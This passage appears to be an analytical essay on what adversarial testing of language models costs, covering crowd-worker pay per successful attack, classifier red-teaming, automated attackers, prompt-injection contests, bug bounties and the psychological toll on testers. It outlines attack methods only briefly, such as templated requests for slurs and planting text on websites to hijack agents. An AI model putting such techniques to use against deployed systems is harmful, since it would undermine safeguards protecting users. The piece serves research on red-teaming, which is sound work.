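Suppose attackers earn $15 an hour and need two minutes per attempt, three people check each apparent error, and the checkers confirm 60 percent of the errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives a price for a simple check. In a study of hate speech on TikTok, people labelled 5,000 items for $416, or about 8.3 cents each.

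| Share of attempts on which the model errs | Attempts per counterexample | Writing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | $1.67 | $0.42 | $2.08 |
| 20% | 8.3 | $4.17 | $0.42 | $4.58 |
| 5% | 33 | $16.67 | $0.42 | $17.08 |
| 1% | 167 | $83.33 | $0.42 | $83.75 |
| 0.1% | 1,667 | $833.33 | $0.42 | $833.75 |

Cheaper checks make little difference to the cost of a counterexample once failures are rare. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Replacing the human checkers with GPT-5.2 would save a developer 41 cents per counterexample, whether each one cost $2 or $800 in total.

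In practice, when a model makes fewer apparent errors, the share that checkers confirm also tends to fall. A better model makes fewer genuine errors, but writers still submit wrong or unclear labels, which then make up a larger share of the apparent errors. Between the first two rounds of Nie and colleagues' inference project, the confirmed share fell from 62 to 49 percent. Writers needed about 5.5 sentences to produce each confirmed error in the first round and 12.3 in the second.

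The formula assumes that people check only the apparent errors. In their writing-assistant study, Bartolo and colleagues collected three validations for every question, including those the model answered correctly. For unaided attackers, wages at $15 an hour would come to about $20 per counterexample, and these checks, at 8.3 cents each, add about $13. A higher fooling rate lowers both costs because each counterexample takes fewer questions. For workers with the best assistant, wages and checks together come to less than $3 per counterexample.

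### What projects have paid

In their randomized study of question writing, Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.75 for five questions, which took two to three minutes. Writers who faced a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. Judging by the final dataset sizes, about 13,600 (27 percent) fooled BERT and about 17,500 (35 percent) fooled ELECTRA. Including the bonus, writers' pay comes to about 70 cents per question that fooled BERT and 58 cents per question that fooled ELECTRA.

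The project cost about $50,000 and took seven months. Writers' pay was about $27,000 of the cost, and the rest covered pilot studies, checks and other expenses. If two thirds of the total went to the two groups that faced a model, each question that fooled a model cost about $1.07. Checkers looked at only a fifth of the questions, so a fully confirmed failure would have cost more.

Kiela and colleagues asked the creators of three inference datasets how much it had cost to write and validate each example. It cost about $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets and close to $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. If the $1.00 figure is an average that includes sentences the model judged correctly, a confirmed failure in the second round cost about $12. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise in later rounds, but they thought each example would be worth more to researchers and tests built this way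 would stay useful for longer.

Attacks on chatbots take longer to write. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowd workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. Wages for all 38,961 attacks came to at least $60,000, or $1.54 per attack. The attackers judged about 35 percent of their attacks successful, so each success cost at least $4.40 in wages. The researchers estimated that the full cost, including engineers' salaries and computing, was at least ten times higher, which comes to $44 or more per success.

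Paying workers per attack also affected the attacks they wrote. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term that started with a given letter and referred to a given group, changing only the letter and the group. This raised their hourly earnings and lowered the apparent price of an attack, but the developer was paying for near-duplicates.

Redwood's story experiment measured the minutes per successful attack directly, so the cost can be calculated without estimating f. Ziegler and colleagues did not know what the contractors earned, because another company handled the contracts. At an assumed $15 an hour, training on attacks raised the cost of a successful attack from $3.25 to $6.50 for contractors with the rewriting tool, and from $5 to $11 for those without it. On the final classifier, the tool saved roughly as much per successful attack as the training had added. Two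 people checked each attack, and a third settled disagreements, which adds about 20 cents at the TikTok study's price.

### Prices of labels, demonstrations and automated attacks

A human preference label usually costs less than a dollar. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts its labels at $0.10 to $0.70 each, with 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work per pair. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) calculates $0.67 for a 304-word example, based on Google's listed price of $0.11 per 50 words.

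In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use a higher figure of $1.30, which they got by dividing Ganguli and colleagues' $60,000 by the number of conversations. This probably overstates the price of a label alone, because the money paid people to write whole attacks as well as to compare replies. The language models in *Human or Synthetic?* wrote and judged a pair for one to two cents.

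Prices for demonstrations are harder to find. Raghavendra and colleagues assume $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-annotated example, but they took this range from Kiela and colleagues, whose examples were single sentences. A full chatbot reply that takes ten minutes to write would cost $2.50 at $15 an hour, and an expert's reply would cost far more.

| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair written and judged by models | $0.01–0.02 | Banerjee and colleagues |
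| Human preference label | $0.10–0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Ordinary inference example, written and checked | $0.50–0.64 | Kiela and colleagues |
| Question that fooled BERT or ELECTRA, mostly unchecked | about $1.07 | Estimated from Kaushik and colleagues |
| Chatbot attack its writer considered successful | $4.40 | Wages only, from Ganguli and colleagues |
| Successful attack on Redwood's final classifier | $6.50–11 | Assumed $15 an hour, times from Ziegler and colleagues |

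Retraining a small model adds almost nothing to these prices. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rented for $1.75 an hour. That is less than 0.02 cents per example.

No comparable price seems to exist for an automated attacker such as GPT-Red. The one or two cents that a model-written preference pair costs is the nearest figure, but an attacker that drafts, tests and revises each attack needs more computing. The developer also has to train the attacker first. If training costs K, each attempt costs m, and the attacker finds N confirmed failures in its lifetime, the average cost per failure is

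K/N + m/(fa) + cv/a.

Suppose training an automated attacker costs $100,000, and each confirmed failure then costs $1, compared with $6.50 for human attackers. The automated attacker becomes cheaper after about 18,000 failures. A company that reuses it on every new model will easily pass that number. A shop with one refund chatbot would do better to hire people or pay for access to someone else's attacker. Both methods include the cost of checking attacks, which is higher per confirmed failure if the automated attacker produces more invalid ones.

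### A price per item is not a price per error removed

Developers want to reduce errors in use for the least money, and neither the cheapest nor the most expensive items always do that. Kaushik and colleagues paid 15 cents for an ordinary question and 70 cents, more than four times as much, for one that fooled BERT. Yet RoBERTa did better on the outside datasets after training on the ordinary questions than after training on the ones that fooled BERT.

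A better measure is the total cost of a repair divided by the number of errors it prevents. If a $10,000 repair lowers the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, a chatbot that answers 10 million messages will make 10,000 fewer errors, at a cost of $1 per error prevented. For a chatbot that answers 100,000 messages, the same repair costs $100 per error prevented. Preventing one dangerous answer could justify either price, so the measure should also weight errors by severity.

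Banerjee and colleagues come closer to this measure by comparing preference data at equal spending. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs from people or from language models, then had another language model compare their replies with reference replies. Model-written pairs brought most of their benefit within a few hundred dollars, then stopped helping. Human pairs for general helpfulness beat the model-written ones only when the researchers spent $13,000, and only for two of the three models, while human pairs for summaries never caught up.

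Training on a small number of human labels could make a model worse. Before this training, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote summaries that beat the reference 41 percent of the time. After training on $300 worth of human-labeled pairs, it won only 20 percent of the time, and it needed about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to return to its original win rate.

The assumed price of $1.30 may make human data look worse than it is. At *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s prices, those 6,000 pairs would cost $600 to $4,200, still more than the few hundred dollars spent on model-written pairs that gave a better result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that human effort went into only a couple of percent of its training pairs but produced most of the improvement. Its human-checked pairs guided the automatic selection of the rest, so comparing separate datasets does not capture their value. None of this money was spent on counterexamples, and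 their price per error removed remains unknown.

### The market for skilled attackers

The crowd-work prices are for attacks that an ordinary worker can produce in minutes. The one serious break in Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers system took 30 hours to develop, or $3,000 of one person's time at an assumed $100 an hour. At that rate, all 1,736 hours of testing would have cost about $174,000.

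Contests shift some of this cost to the contestants. In October 2026, the testing company Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with an indirect prompt injection competition offering $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Sponsors know the bill in advance, however many hours people spend, and many contestants may earn nothing. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on Anthropic's earlier bounty programme, which would cost about $71,000 even at $15 an hour.

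Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. When the platform opened in 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the most successful was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent may now require planting text on a website or forum, which takes more technical skill. In the cost formula, t rises because each attempt takes more work, and w rises because fewer people can do it.

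Fredrikson's company sells access to such people, so he has an interest in describing them as scarce. He also said the platform's community, about 15,000 people judging by the membership of its chat channel, had not shrunk, though keeping it engaged took a lot of work. He thought an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The relaunched platform offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to work on tests for clients.

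Payments for software flaws have risen as well. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. These payments are for software vulnerabilities, not wrong or harmful model answers, so they are not prices for counterexamples, but they show what a company will pay for a severe failure it can reproduce. OpenAI pays extra for a reliable demonstration because it helps engineers isolate the cause and develop a fix.

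### Harm to the people who do the work

Wages don't measure how the work affects attackers and checkers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes a job that can involve playing a harasser or a terrorist, inventing a plan such a person might follow, and judging how harmful the model's answer is. It found little empirical research on the psychological effects of this work.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that attackers face a risk that content moderators do not, because attackers help create the material as well as read it. The paper cites interviews in which testers reported guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. It also cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed signs of stress although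 they knew the learner was not real, and still showed some stress when the learner communicated only by text.

Other parts of their case rest on more distant comparisons, such as trauma among slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed. This evidence makes lasting harm plausible but cannot show how common it is among people who attack language models.

Ganguli and colleagues found little distress among workers who read and rated other people's attacks. Their survey received 49 responses from a group of 15 workers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.24 for feeling ashamed and 1.73 for feeling attentive. But answering was optional, and anyone who found the work upsetting could have stopped working before filling in the survey. The researchers also report, based on informal feedback, that the attackers enjoyed their task.

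The project also gave its workers more protection than many get. The instructions warned people what they might see and told attackers to choose only topics they could tolerate. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with each other and the research staff. Most attackers were paid by the piece, but reviewers earned at least $20 an hour regardless of output, because specialists the researchers consulted had warned that quotas add to the stress.

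Pendse and colleagues want employers to adapt practices from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, whose work makes similar demands. This is difficult because many testers are not regular employees and may have no health benefits, and because confidentiality rules can stop them from talking about what they have seen.

Protecting the workers who write attacks raises the cost of each counterexample. If a quarter of paid time goes to breaks and support, an attacker paid $15 an hour costs $20 per hour of attacking. Protection can also leave gaps in the data. For example, DeepMind collected fewer attacks on some of Sparrow's rules, partly to spare its workers.

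The burden on people also changes as the model gets harder to fool. At the earlier example's 1 percent error rate, they make 167 attempts for each confirmed failure. They read fewer harmful answers because the model usually refuses, but they write many more harmful requests. This is one of the better reasons to automate repetitive attacks, though people would still have to read some of the results.

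### Two readings of a rising cost

Developers tend to treat a rise in the effort needed to find counterexamples as evidence that repair works. The best support for this view comes from Wallace and colleagues' twenty rounds, in which the fooling rate fell only for writers who faced an updated model. Boredom or a shortage of ideas therefore cannot fully explain the drop. The retrained model had become harder to fool, at least for that kind of writer on those ten passages.

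The price could also rise because retraining removed only the easy failures. Suppose 10 percent of attempts expose an easy failure and another 0.5 percent expose a hard one. At 50 cents per attempt, a confirmed failure costs about $5 to find. If retraining removes every easy failure and no hard ones, the price rises to $100. The model is better for most users, but a patient attacker looking for the hard failures can find them as easily as before.

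Redwood's results look more like this second case. The cost of an attack doubled, but a staff member could still find a blatant failure in about 40 minutes, or $10 of work at $15 an hour. A developer who tracked only the cost of single-message attacks on Dinan and colleagues' filter would also have missed its weakness to replies within a conversation.

The cost of finding a failure depends on the supply of skilled attackers as well as on the model. If the best attackers leave for better-paid work, the cost rises even if the model stays the same. Developers can separate these causes by having the same attackers work on the old and new models in random order, without knowing which is which, as Redwood did. They also need attackers who use different methods, because if the cost has risen only for familiar attacks, the repair has probably left other failures unfixed.
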